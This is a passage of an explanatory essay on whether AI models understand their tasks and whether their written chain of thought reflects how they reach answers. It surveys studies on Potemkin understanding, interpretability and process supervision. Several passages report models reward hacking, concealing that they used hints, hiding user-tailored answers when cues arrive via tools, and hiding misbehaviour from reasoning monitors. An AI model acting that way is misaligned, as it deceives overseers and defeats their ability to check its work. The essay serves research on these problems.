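Block would treat good conversation as evidence of intelligence until he learned that the replies came from a list. He admits he cannot say exactly what kind of processing intelligence requires, but suspects it involves general principles of learning and problem solving. Unlike Searle, he thinks some systems that only manipulate symbols are intelligent, so evidence that a program used such principles to work out its replies could persuade him. The same evidence could persuade a functionalist if the program's internal states also played the roles that beliefs and goals play in people.

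Dennett would want a longer and more varied conversation. If the system kept giving answers that made sense only on the assumption that it understood the subject, he would say it did. If it explained a story well but went wrong as soon as someone changed an unimportant detail, that assumption would no longer predict its behaviour, and he would have reason to drop the assumption.

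## What do tests find when they look behind correct answers?

Searle, Block and Dennett argued about imaginary machines, but researchers can test real ones. They can take a task that a system does well and change the wording, numbers or setting in a way that shouldn't trouble anyone who understands the task. They can reverse the task, for example by asking a system that writes stories to answer questions about one. They can also examine the computation inside the system.

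### Changing what should not matter

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could get the same sum right or wrong depending on which objects it was adding up. When a user had 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, the model gave the correct total of 9 in all three trials. When the user had 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. The later GPT-4 did not make this mistake.

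A test like this is fair only if the changed version is about as hard as the original. Kumar and colleagues also cite work in which models did worse at arithmetic in base 9 than in base 10. In base 9 the columns stand for ones, nines and eighty-ones, so 27 + 62 is 100. People who understand carrying can do this sum, but most would make more mistakes than in base 10, so a model's lower score means little until we know how much lower a person's would be. Some models also lost marks when researchers changed only the numbers in a popular set of school mathematics problems, which is more worrying because the new problems should have been about as hard as the old ones.

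Language models have sometimes been better at producing work than at understanding it, whereas most people can follow a novel they could never have written. In 2024, *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* in Science News described a study in which GPT-4 and other models often could not answer questions about AI-generated text and images.

An apparent failure may also be the fault of the test. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-examined answers marked wrong. Some were real mistakes. In other cases the question was ambiguous, the official solution was wrong, or an automatic grader had rejected a correct answer because it was in an unfamiliar mathematical form. After the re-grading, the best models had few marks left to gain on leading physics benchmarks.

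### Defining a concept and using it

Teachers usually assume that a student who defines a haiku correctly could also recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same assumption is safe for language models.

Mancoridis and colleagues start from why exams work. An exam covers very few of the possible questions about a subject, but people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Suppose that pupils who misunderstand prime numbers make only two mistakes: counting 1 as prime and leaving out 2 because it is even. A teacher can then check the whole class by asking about 1 and 2. They call such a set of questions a keystone, because any person who answers them all correctly must have the concept right. But a machine might go wrong in a way that no pupil does, perhaps by calling 15 prime whenever someone spells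 it out as "fifteen", and still pass the teacher's test. They call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

The researchers used definitions as their keystones. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After each correct definition, the researchers asked the model to classify examples, write an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not qualify. The models got 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks wrong. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme.

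On classification, the models got a little over a quarter of the examples wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues report this as an average "potemkin rate" of 0.55 because they doubled the error rate so that guessing, which gets half the answers wrong, would score 1.

A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, undid the same doubling for two further tests in the study. In one, a model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, had to judge whether what it had written was an example. In the other, the model answered an exam question, wrote related questions, answered those either correctly or with a deliberate error, and then marked its own answers. The table shows how often some of the models contradicted themselves.

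| Model | Misjudged its own example | Mismarked its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 8% | 33% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 2% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 2% | 25% |

Reasoning models, which write out steps before they answer, were much more consistent about their own examples than other models from the same makers, but less consistent when they marked their own answers. It is unclear why, or how much a marking error tells us about understanding. Claude 3.5 correctly worked out that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, and then marked its own answer wrong. If a teacher did that, we would probably think she had made a marking mistake, not that she had never understood cousins.

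The study's main weakness is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, and the rhyme example is fairly convincing. Other tasks are less clear-cut. In the psychology task, the models had to decide whether posts from the Reddit forum "AmIOverreacting" showed particular biases, and behavioural scientists supplied the official answers. Someone who can define the sunk cost fallacy, which is carrying on with something because of what one has already spent on it, might still disagree with an expert about whether a post shows it.

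A definition alone may be too easy a test of understanding. We might not trust a student who can recite the quadratic formula until she has used it a few times. The researchers therefore also looked separately at concepts that a model had both defined and applied correctly several times. The model did only modestly better on further examples of these concepts.

The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the study on late-2026 models. The nearest recent tests give mixed results. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) asked models to judge definitions that the researchers had spoiled. No model noticed the problem in 69 of these definitions, 62 of which were missing a part. For example, the original definition of "conversational" described an interaction *between the user and the system* that resembles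 a human dialogue, and the spoiled version left out who was interacting. Claude Opus 4.6, a since-superseded Anthropic model, accepted another incomplete definition but supplied the missing part in its written reasoning. Human readers often fill such gaps too, and the paper concedes that people would find them hard to spot.

In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), models looked for counterexamples to definitions and tried to repair the definitions, as philosophers do, but did not seem to benefit from repeating the process. This study did not compare models with humans either. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), however, reports that reasoning makes models more robust when working out what people believe.

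The crude failures have declined most clearly, such as GPT-3's trouble with ducks and GPT-4o's tendency to reject its own examples. Models seem to have struggled for longer to notice when a plausible definition is incomplete.

### Predicting orbits without Newton

In the early 1600s the astronomer Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very well. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also covers tides and falling apples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

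Researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It then predicted orbits in new solar systems with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Next they trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. A network that was already using something like this law should have needed only a few examples to predict the force elsewhere.

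The transformer's predictions were poor, even for our own solar system. The researchers also trained it on forces from thousands of solar systems and had a program search for formulas that fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) and did not depend on distance. When the researchers replaced the transformer with a simple prediction method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

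All five samples came from one network after the same extra training, so the transformer was computing a single function throughout. Vafa and colleagues write that it behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. More likely, no short formula fitted its predictions well, and the search returned a different poor fit each time. This is still a failure to use Newton's law.

In the main simulation, the planets were so light that their masses barely affected any orbit, so the network could hardly have inferred a planet's mass, and therefore the force on it, from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues largely dealt with this problem. In the test on our solar system, they rescaled the forces so that the planet's mass cancelled out. In the larger test, they gave the network two true forces from each trajectory. They also simulated pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths do reveal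 those masses, and the network's predictions implied another wrong law.

The researchers ran a smaller test on three large reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's position at 450 moments and the true force at ten of them, and had to predict the remaining forces. Most of the results were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data, but the researchers did not tell them that the numbers were forces, so they had to recognise the law from ten values. A good physics student would probably have tried an inverse-square law. However, the test used only five solar systems, and stronger models have since replaced all three.

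The small transformer may still have understood something despite its failure. Kepler also predicted orbits without a law of gravity, and he understood a good deal about how planets move, though not why.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Vafa and colleagues tested what a network had learned by giving it a new task. Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that produce the same output for every possible input, so the networks could differ only internally.

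One skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents for the next generation. A small network drew each image by computing the colour of each point from its position. Visitors mostly followed whatever looked interesting and eventually arrived at a skull. Kumar and colleagues then took a network with the same layout but random starting weights, which are the strengths of its connections. They trained it to copy the skull using stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. The resulting skull looks identical to the original.

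These networks are so simple that researchers can display what each neuron computes as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, most of the pictures are disorderly, and symmetry appears only in the final layer.

The difference is clearest when the researchers vary one weight at a time and redraw the skull after each change. In the bred network, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the skull in ways that break its symmetry and don't correspond to any feature of a face.

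For example, suppose two programs each draw a face with one eye 3 centimetres to the left of the nose and the other 3 centimetres to the right. The first program stores the number 3 once and uses it for both eyes, while the second stores it separately for each eye. The faces are identical, but changing a stored 3 to a 4 moves both eyes in the first program's face and only one in the second's.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because information about one thing, such as the symmetry of the skull, sits in separate pieces. It is entangled because things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing a weight that alters an eye also bends the jaw. They suggest that large language models may have the same defect, which would make it harder for them to extend an idea to unfamiliar cases or to learn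 new ideas. In the terms of *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), two networks can be equivalent in everything an observer records and still respond differently when someone intervenes.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network was tidy in a way they had missed, with its information held in combinations of neurons instead of single ones. They varied many weights together in random directions. The trained network's skull still lost its shape, while the bred network's skull kept changing in meaningful ways.

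It is harder to draw conclusions about language models from these skulls. The trained network learned from a single picture, so storing symmetry only once would have been of little use. It would be much more useful in a model that learns from millions of faces, and Kumar and colleagues allow that more data might help. Their evidence about large models comes mostly from behaviour, such as the sums with ducks. They point out that a newer model that stops making such a mistake could still be fractured inside, just as the trained network is even though it draws a perfect skull. That is true, but it means that good behaviour can never count against the hypothesis, so testing it properly requires evidence from inside large models.

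### What single neurons do

Recent evidence from inside large models is more encouraging than the skull example. Researchers had long thought single neurons were hard to interpret because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that most neurons are fairly easy to understand. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. Many jobs that look unrelated seem to have grown out of one another. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".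 Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and admits that the percentage depends on what one counts as a single job.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examined both what makes each neuron in a model fire and what the neuron adds to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. For example, one neuron in a Llama model adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper.

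*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion study to Cammarata's essay, tested whether such interpretations predict when a neuron fires. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also acknowledge that some neurons do have several unrelated functions.

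Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that common methods for interpreting neural networks can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Their title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead fish. Being able to interpret individual neurons also doesn't make a whole model understandable. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or part of one). In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, although the share of neurons needed fell.

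These findings answer only part of the question that Kumar and colleagues raised. They suggested that neurons with several unrelated functions are probably a consequence of fracture and entanglement, so finding few such neurons counts against their view. But a network can be fractured even if each neuron has one clear function. Similarly, every clerk in a company could have one clear job while the shop and the website kept separate price lists. An auditor who interviewed the clerks one by one would find nothing wrong. The problem would appear only when someone raised a price in the shop and forgot to change it on the website.

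A language model could likewise have separate, legible groups of neurons for adding in physics problems and in accounts. Researchers could test this by disabling the neurons that add in one kind of problem and checking whether the model gets worse at the other. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which generally represent concepts related to the fact. The model might store the fact several times, or many neurons might each hold a part of it.

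Looking inside a model can also reveal knowledge that doesn't show in its answers. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the methods they tested for making models forget hazardous information seemed to hide it rather than remove it.

### Evidence of general procedures

Some networks do learn a procedure that works in every case. On an ordinary clock, 9 + 7 is 4. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to do this kind of addition on a clock with 113 hours. At first the network got only the sums in its training data right, but after much more training it could do the others too. The researchers found that it had learned to represent numbers as rotations and add them by combining the rotations, which works for any sum on the clock. Kumar and colleagues allow that large models might unify their fractured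 procedures in a similar way, though nobody knows when that happens.

Larger models often seem to combine several rougher methods. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which Claude added 36 and 59 partly by estimating that the total was around 92, which they count as a sign of fracture. But the same study found that Claude separately worked out that the last digit must be 5, because 6 + 9 ends in 5. Together the two results give 95. The same two steps can handle many other sums, so Claude wasn't just recalling a memorised answer, although schools don't teach addition this way.

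The orbital study also contains some evidence of transferable learning. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When they trained these networks to reproduce the whole board, the reproductions often had pieces in the wrong places but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. The networks had apparently encoded little more than they needed to predict legal moves. Even so, what they had learned was useful for other tasks. After training on which colour had more pieces, a transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that had not.

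### What a failure shows

People also apply concepts well in one setting and badly in another. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. To check it, people need to turn over the E and the 7, but most leave the 7 alone. In another version, the cards show people's drinks and ages, and the rule is that beer drinkers must be of legal age. The logic is the same, but hardly anyone forgets to check what the under-age customer is drinking.

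This does not show that people fail to understand the rule about beer, and the Potemkin study does not show that GPT-4o has no idea what a rhyme is. Mancoridis and colleagues define understanding very strictly, as judging every possible instance of a concept correctly, and few people would meet that standard for sonnets or cognitive biases. If understanding instead means being able to explain a concept, apply it to new cases and recognise errors, a system can have some of these abilities without the others. In the rhyme example, GPT-4o explained the concept and recognised the error but failed to apply the concept.

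A failure shows that a system's ability is narrower than its correct answers suggested. An error is more serious if it survives a second look. A teacher who writes "their" for "there" will probably correct it on rereading, but a pupil who doesn't know the difference will not. An error is also more serious if it depends on something irrelevant, because it is then hard to foresee. We know roughly which mistakes to expect from a person who can define a haiku, such as miscounting the syllables. GPT-3's failure with ducks was harder to foresee, because few people would have thought to test a system on ducks after it had passed on stationery.

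## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

A reasoning model writes out steps before it answers, and researchers call this text its chain of thought. It is the easiest part of the model's work to inspect, because anyone can read it. But the steps may be wrong even when the answer is right, and even sound steps may have little to do with how the model reached the answer.

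### Marking the answer or the steps

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. A teacher who marks the steps will catch the mistake, but one who marks only the answer will give full marks, and the pupil will go on to simplify 13/39 to 1/9 in the same way.

AI developers have the same choice when they train a model. Outcome supervision bases feedback only on the final answer, while process supervision gives feedback on each step. The feedback often comes from a reward model, a second network trained to score solutions.

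*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) includes a problem that asks for the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than three times the numerator. Suppose a reward model estimates how likely each step of the following solution is to be right.

| Step | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|
| Call the numerator *x*, so the denominator is 3*x* − 7 | 0.95 |
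| Then *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 2/5 | 0.90 |
| So 5*x* = 6*x* − 14 | 0.99 |
| So *x* = 14 | 0.60 |

Lightman and colleagues score a solution by the probability that every step is correct, which they calculate by multiplying the step scores. Here the score is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.60, or about 0.51. All four steps are correct, and so is the answer, since 14/35 is 2/5. The score is low because the reward model gave the last step only 0.60. Step scores are only estimates, and multiplying them can give a long solution a low score even when each step scores high. For example, twenty steps at 0.97 each give 0.54.

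### What happened when developers tried both

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. It used GSM8K, a set of school word problems. One model learned from final answers, apart from five worked examples in its prompt. Another learned to imitate solutions that people had written. When a reward model picked the best of many attempts, the two did about equally well. The first got 16.6% of final answers wrong, and the second 14.8%.

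Checking the steps gave a different result. Among solutions with the right answer, 12.4% of the first model's contained a mistake in the steps, compared with 4.4% of the second's. These figures are rough, because the people who checked the steps often disagreed. The 12.4% would have been 2.1% if a mistake counted only when both checkers found it, and 22.8% if it counted when either did.

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, used harder competition problems and paid people to label 800,000 solution steps. They used these labels to train a reward model that chose among another model's solutions, but did not train the model that wrote the solutions on them. The reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. The two reward models were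 trained on different data, but process supervision also gave better results in a smaller comparison that used the same data for both methods.

In all of these comparisons, the researchers counted a choice as correct if its final answer was correct. They showed that marking steps is a good way to get right answers, so if another method got more right answers, that would be a reason to stop marking steps.

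*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model rewarded for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the right place, regardless of the reasoning's content. During training, its score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek had also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps but abandoned this for three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Checking whether a step is right is also hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive at scale. Finally, a model trained against a learned scorer ends up reward hacking, which means getting high scores without doing the task they are meant to measure.

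The last of these objections is the strongest, but it applies to *training* on step scores. If an examiner marks the steps of a finished solution but never uses the marks for training, the model has no chance to learn to please the examiner.

Researchers still mark individual steps, mostly with labels that are easier to produce. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes how they came to estimate the quality of a step by having a model continue from it many times and counting how often it reached the right answer. If eight of ten continuations from 5*x* = 6*x* − 14 reach the correct answer, 14, the step scores 0.8. This form of process supervision still relies on outcomes, so a mistake gets a high score if the model usually notices and repairs it. *LeanPRM* instead uses labels from the proof checker Lean to train a model to mark reasoning written in ordinary language.

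*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that existing markers of this kind usually failed on problems harder than those in the standard sets, and did worse than language models asked to criticise a solution step by step.

### Olympiad proofs

By early 2025 reasoning models were doing as well as strong school competitors on tests like the AIME. According to the paper *DeepSeek-R1*, the model's competition scores would have qualified it for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have to write full proofs. When Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested it on the olympiad's problems in *Proof or Bluff?*, it scored an average of 2 points out of 42.

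They gave the six problems from the 2025 olympiad to eleven models, with four attempts each. Four experts marked the proofs, two for each problem. All four were former members of national olympiad teams or finalists in team selection. The best model, a May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points. Seven of the eleven scored below 5%.

The models often called a crucial step trivial and skipped it, or checked a pattern in a few small cases and assumed it always held. That habit does little harm when only the answer counts. Another habit came more directly from training, in which developers teach models to put the final answer in a box so that a program can find it. One model, QwQ, correctly found that the solution to a problem was every even number, but then boxed the number 2. People usually know when they have failed to solve an olympiad problem, but the models nearly always claimed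 success.

Models were also poor at marking proofs. Petrov and colleagues gave three models the marking scheme and a correct solution, and two of them gave scores that were far too high. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points, while the experts had given them 0.9.

Olympiad problems are much harder than AIME problems, so the switch to marking proofs doesn't fully explain the low scores. Still, the study showed that good answers had been a poor guide to whether these models could prove anything. The experts saw only the finished proofs, not the reasoning that the models had written beforehand, so this was still an outcome evaluation, though a proof contains more to check than an answer alone.

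The models then improved quickly. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The training company Enterprise DNA reports that in March 2026 GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the new USA olympiad, against 74% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 47% for Claude Opus 4.6. A jury of three models marked the work, to reduce the tendency of models to favour their own. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 RedNote's model became the first AI system to get full marks at the international competition. The organisers marked its proofs. A Ukrainian report, *Наздогнав людей* (InternetUA, 2026), adds that Huawei also announced a perfect score, and that only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved one.

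Petrov and colleagues suspected that existing training methods might not be enough for work this exact. Sixteen months later, the gap they had found between giving correct answers and writing correct proofs had closed, at least for competition problems.

### Faithfulness

Suppose a pupil finds the answer 14 in the back of the book and then writes out the four steps in the table above. Every step is sound, so a teacher who marks steps will give full marks, even though the pupil didn't use those steps to get the answer.

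Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what determined the answer. Claude gave an unfaithful explanation when Anthropic's researchers asked how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95. It described carrying the one, as schools teach, but the researchers had found a different method inside the network.

If a model adds two numbers correctly but misdescribes how it did so, a reader who only wants the sum isn't harmed. The accuracy of the written reasoning matters more when a reader can't check everything important about the answer. If a model recommends one job applicant over another and gives three good reasons, an employer would still want to know whether the applicant's surname had changed the recommendation.

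Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested for hidden influences of this kind. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions, first without and then with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If a model switched to that answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and faithful reasoning should have mentioned the hint. The six kinds of hint included a user's opinion and an answer key in the question's metadata. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had swayed it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than faithful reasoning, so greater length does not indicate that reasoning is faithful.

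The Anthropic researchers also found that rewarding correct answers made models' reasoning a little more faithful at first, but the improvement then stopped. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

The study covered two models, both now superseded, and only multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer without much reasoning. Its percentages also depend heavily on details of the test. Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and found that they mentioned the hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure, but Young's hints were blunter, the model may have changed in the meantime, and the judge used a broader standard for what counted as a mention. Changing only the method of judging moved Qwen3.5-27B's score from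 68.3% to 98.9%.

The comparisons between types of hint may be more reliable than the percentages themselves. Models reported using a leaked answer key 79% of the time, but reported following what was supposedly their own earlier answer only 36% of the time. By a rough keyword count, they mentioned hints about 88% of the time in their reasoning and about 29% of the time in the reply that followed. Young takes this gap as a sign that models suppress the admission. A simpler explanation is that a short reply to a multiple-choice question leaves out nearly everything. Either way, someone who sees only the reply will miss most of what the reasoning discloses.

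A newer study by Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, used more recent models and more realistic influences. It tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. The models answered questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and could see evidence of the user's politics. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails. It appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output, as it might if an AI agent had searched the user's inbox.

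When a model's answer matched the user's preference, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models disclosed this less often when evidence of the preference came from a tool rather than a user message, and less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The gap in disclosure between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning barely changed it.

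Some of the reasoning may have left out the evidence about the user because that evidence didn't affect the answer. Only about half of the answers took the user's side, and some of those might have done so without the evidence. The researchers reduced this problem by excluding questions on which a model took a firm position when it had no evidence about the user. The result is worrying for anyone who supervises agents, because agents get much of their information from tools. Neither this study nor Young's included the leading closed models.

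Planted hints are artificial, but reasoning can be unfaithful without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for models that gave the same answer to contradictory questions. If a model says yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, says yes again when the rivers are swapped, and gives a good argument both times, the arguments can't be producing the yes. Models that reason at length did better on such tests, though not perfectly.

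Training can also make written reasoning a better guide to how a model reached its answer. *CRoS* (2026) describes a method that rewards reasoning for having a causal effect on the answer. In one example, seven models abandoned a correct answer of 1 for a hinted answer of 0. Most invented a justification for 0, but the model trained with the new method wrote that it was matching the answer provided, so a reader could see why it was wrong.

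### Is a trace just more output?

Richardson and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a model produces its chain of thought in the same way as its answer, one word after another, so the chain of thought is itself an output. Someone who asks to see the model's process may therefore get a second product that only looks like a process.

They make the same complaint about scoring steps, which they think checks the trace more closely but still doesn't check the activity. A step score gives no credit for trying an approach and discarding it, or for realising that the question was badly framed. Scoring steps may even do harm, and they cite evidence that training on the content of a model's reasoning can teach the model to keep misbehaving but leave the misbehaviour out of its reasoning. Having several models debate a question can also be an imitation of process. When the models are similar,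 debate adds little to a simple majority vote.

Other evidence also supports the objection. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a study which found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. DeepSeek-R1's style is also partly meant to help readers. An earlier version mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language and accepted slightly worse performance.

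But a text can be an output and also part of the process. A woman who multiplies 4,738 by 629 on paper needs the figures she writes down, because she couldn't hold all those digits in her head. A model can similarly read back what it has written and build on it. Richardson and colleagues accept that on hard enough tasks the written steps help the model reach its answer. Researchers can test whether they did so in a particular case.

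### Changing a step

One test is to alter a step and see whether the answer changes. In the fraction problem, a researcher could replace 5*x* = 6*x* − 14 with 5*x* = 6*x* − 12, delete everything after it and have the model continue. If the model answers 12, it was relying on that line. If it still answers 14, it either detected the error or reached the answer some other way.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, did this thousands of times, mainly with Gemma-2-9B, a small model from 2024. They used only problems that the model had already solved. The altered step led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K, 22.3% on a broad test of knowledge, and 40.9% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in harder arithmetic problems, the model carried the error through 64.5% of the time, so the kind of alteration was not the main reason for the difference.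 A small model trained to reason was less easily misled throughout.

The written steps seem to matter more as problems get harder for the model. Jia and Mu are pessimistic about supervising models by reading their reasoning. They argue that the model ignores the text on easy problems, and that on hard ones it follows a bad step before anyone can intervene. The second point seems too pessimistic. If a wrong step led to the wrong answer, someone reading the reasoning afterwards can find out what went wrong, which is most of what one would want from a record.

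An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. An accountant who found that someone had altered a figure in her notes would correct it and reach the same total, even though she was using the notes. Jia and Mu therefore tried to separate cases in which the model openly corrected the error from those in which it carried on without mentioning it. The share of silent cases ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions they gave the model that sorted them. Two people who sorted a sample by hand agreed almost every time, and judged more of the cases silent than the study's main method had.

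Another version of the test removes a step from the model's reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tried this on four larger models, including Claude Opus. For three of them, removing a step usually made no difference on simple problems. It changed the answer more often, in 28% to 35% of cases, when the problem contained conflicting evidence, such as a film review that praised the story and condemned the acting. The fourth, MiniMax-M2.5, depended on its steps for every task, even judging a review with only one clue, so the same written reasoning could affect the answer in one model but not in another.

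*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports the objection that tests like these measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how it works inside. The objection is correct, and Jia and Mu claim only to have tested whether the written reasoning affects the answer. But reading the text alone can't show that, and their test counters the suspicion that written reasoning never affects the answer.

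If altering a model's written reasoning changes its answer, that does not show that the reasoning is complete. A boy may need pencil and paper for a long division and still not write down that he copied the first digit from his neighbour. If a teacher altered one of his later lines, his answer would change, because he was using the written working. To find out whether he had copied the first digit, she would have to move him to another desk and see whether he still got it right.

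## Can the process of a creative system be scored?

Researchers in computational creativity have been trying since about 2001 to score software that makes poems and pictures, but they have disagreed about what to score and where to look for it. Unlike a sum, a poem or picture has no right answer that would help researchers tell when a model's working went wrong.

### Scoring only the output

Graeme Ritchie, whose numerical scheme became the most widely used in the field, proposed ignoring the process. Jordanous (2012), in the thesis *Evaluating computational creativity*, sets out Ritchie's 18 criteria in plain words. They start by rating each output from 0 to 1 on typicality, which is how far it belongs to the intended kind, and on value, which is how good an example of that kind it is. Ritchie judged novelty by comparing the outputs with the *inspiring set*, the examples that guided whoever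 built the program.

Suppose a developer uses 20 published limericks to build a program that writes limericks. Readers rate ten of its poems, two of which are copies of the published ones. Poem 9 has seven lines and no rhymes, but the readers find it very funny.

| Poem | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
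| Value | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Copied | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |

Let *R* be the ten poems and *I* the inspiring set, and let *n* stand for the number of poems in a set. An evaluator might count a poem as highly valued (*V*) if it scores at least 0.6 for value, and as atypical (*A*) if it scores at most 0.4 for typicality. Five of the criteria then give these results:

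| Criterion | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average value | sum of values in *R* ÷ *n*(*R*) | 4.7 ÷ 10 = 0.47 |
| Share highly valued | *n*(*V*) ÷ *n*(*R*) | 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4 |
| Share highly valued and atypical | *n*(*V* ∩ *A*) ÷ *n*(*R*) | 1 ÷ 10 = 0.1 |
| Share not copied | 1 − *n*(*I* ∩ *R*) ÷ *n*(*R*) | 1 − 2 ÷ 10 = 0.8 |
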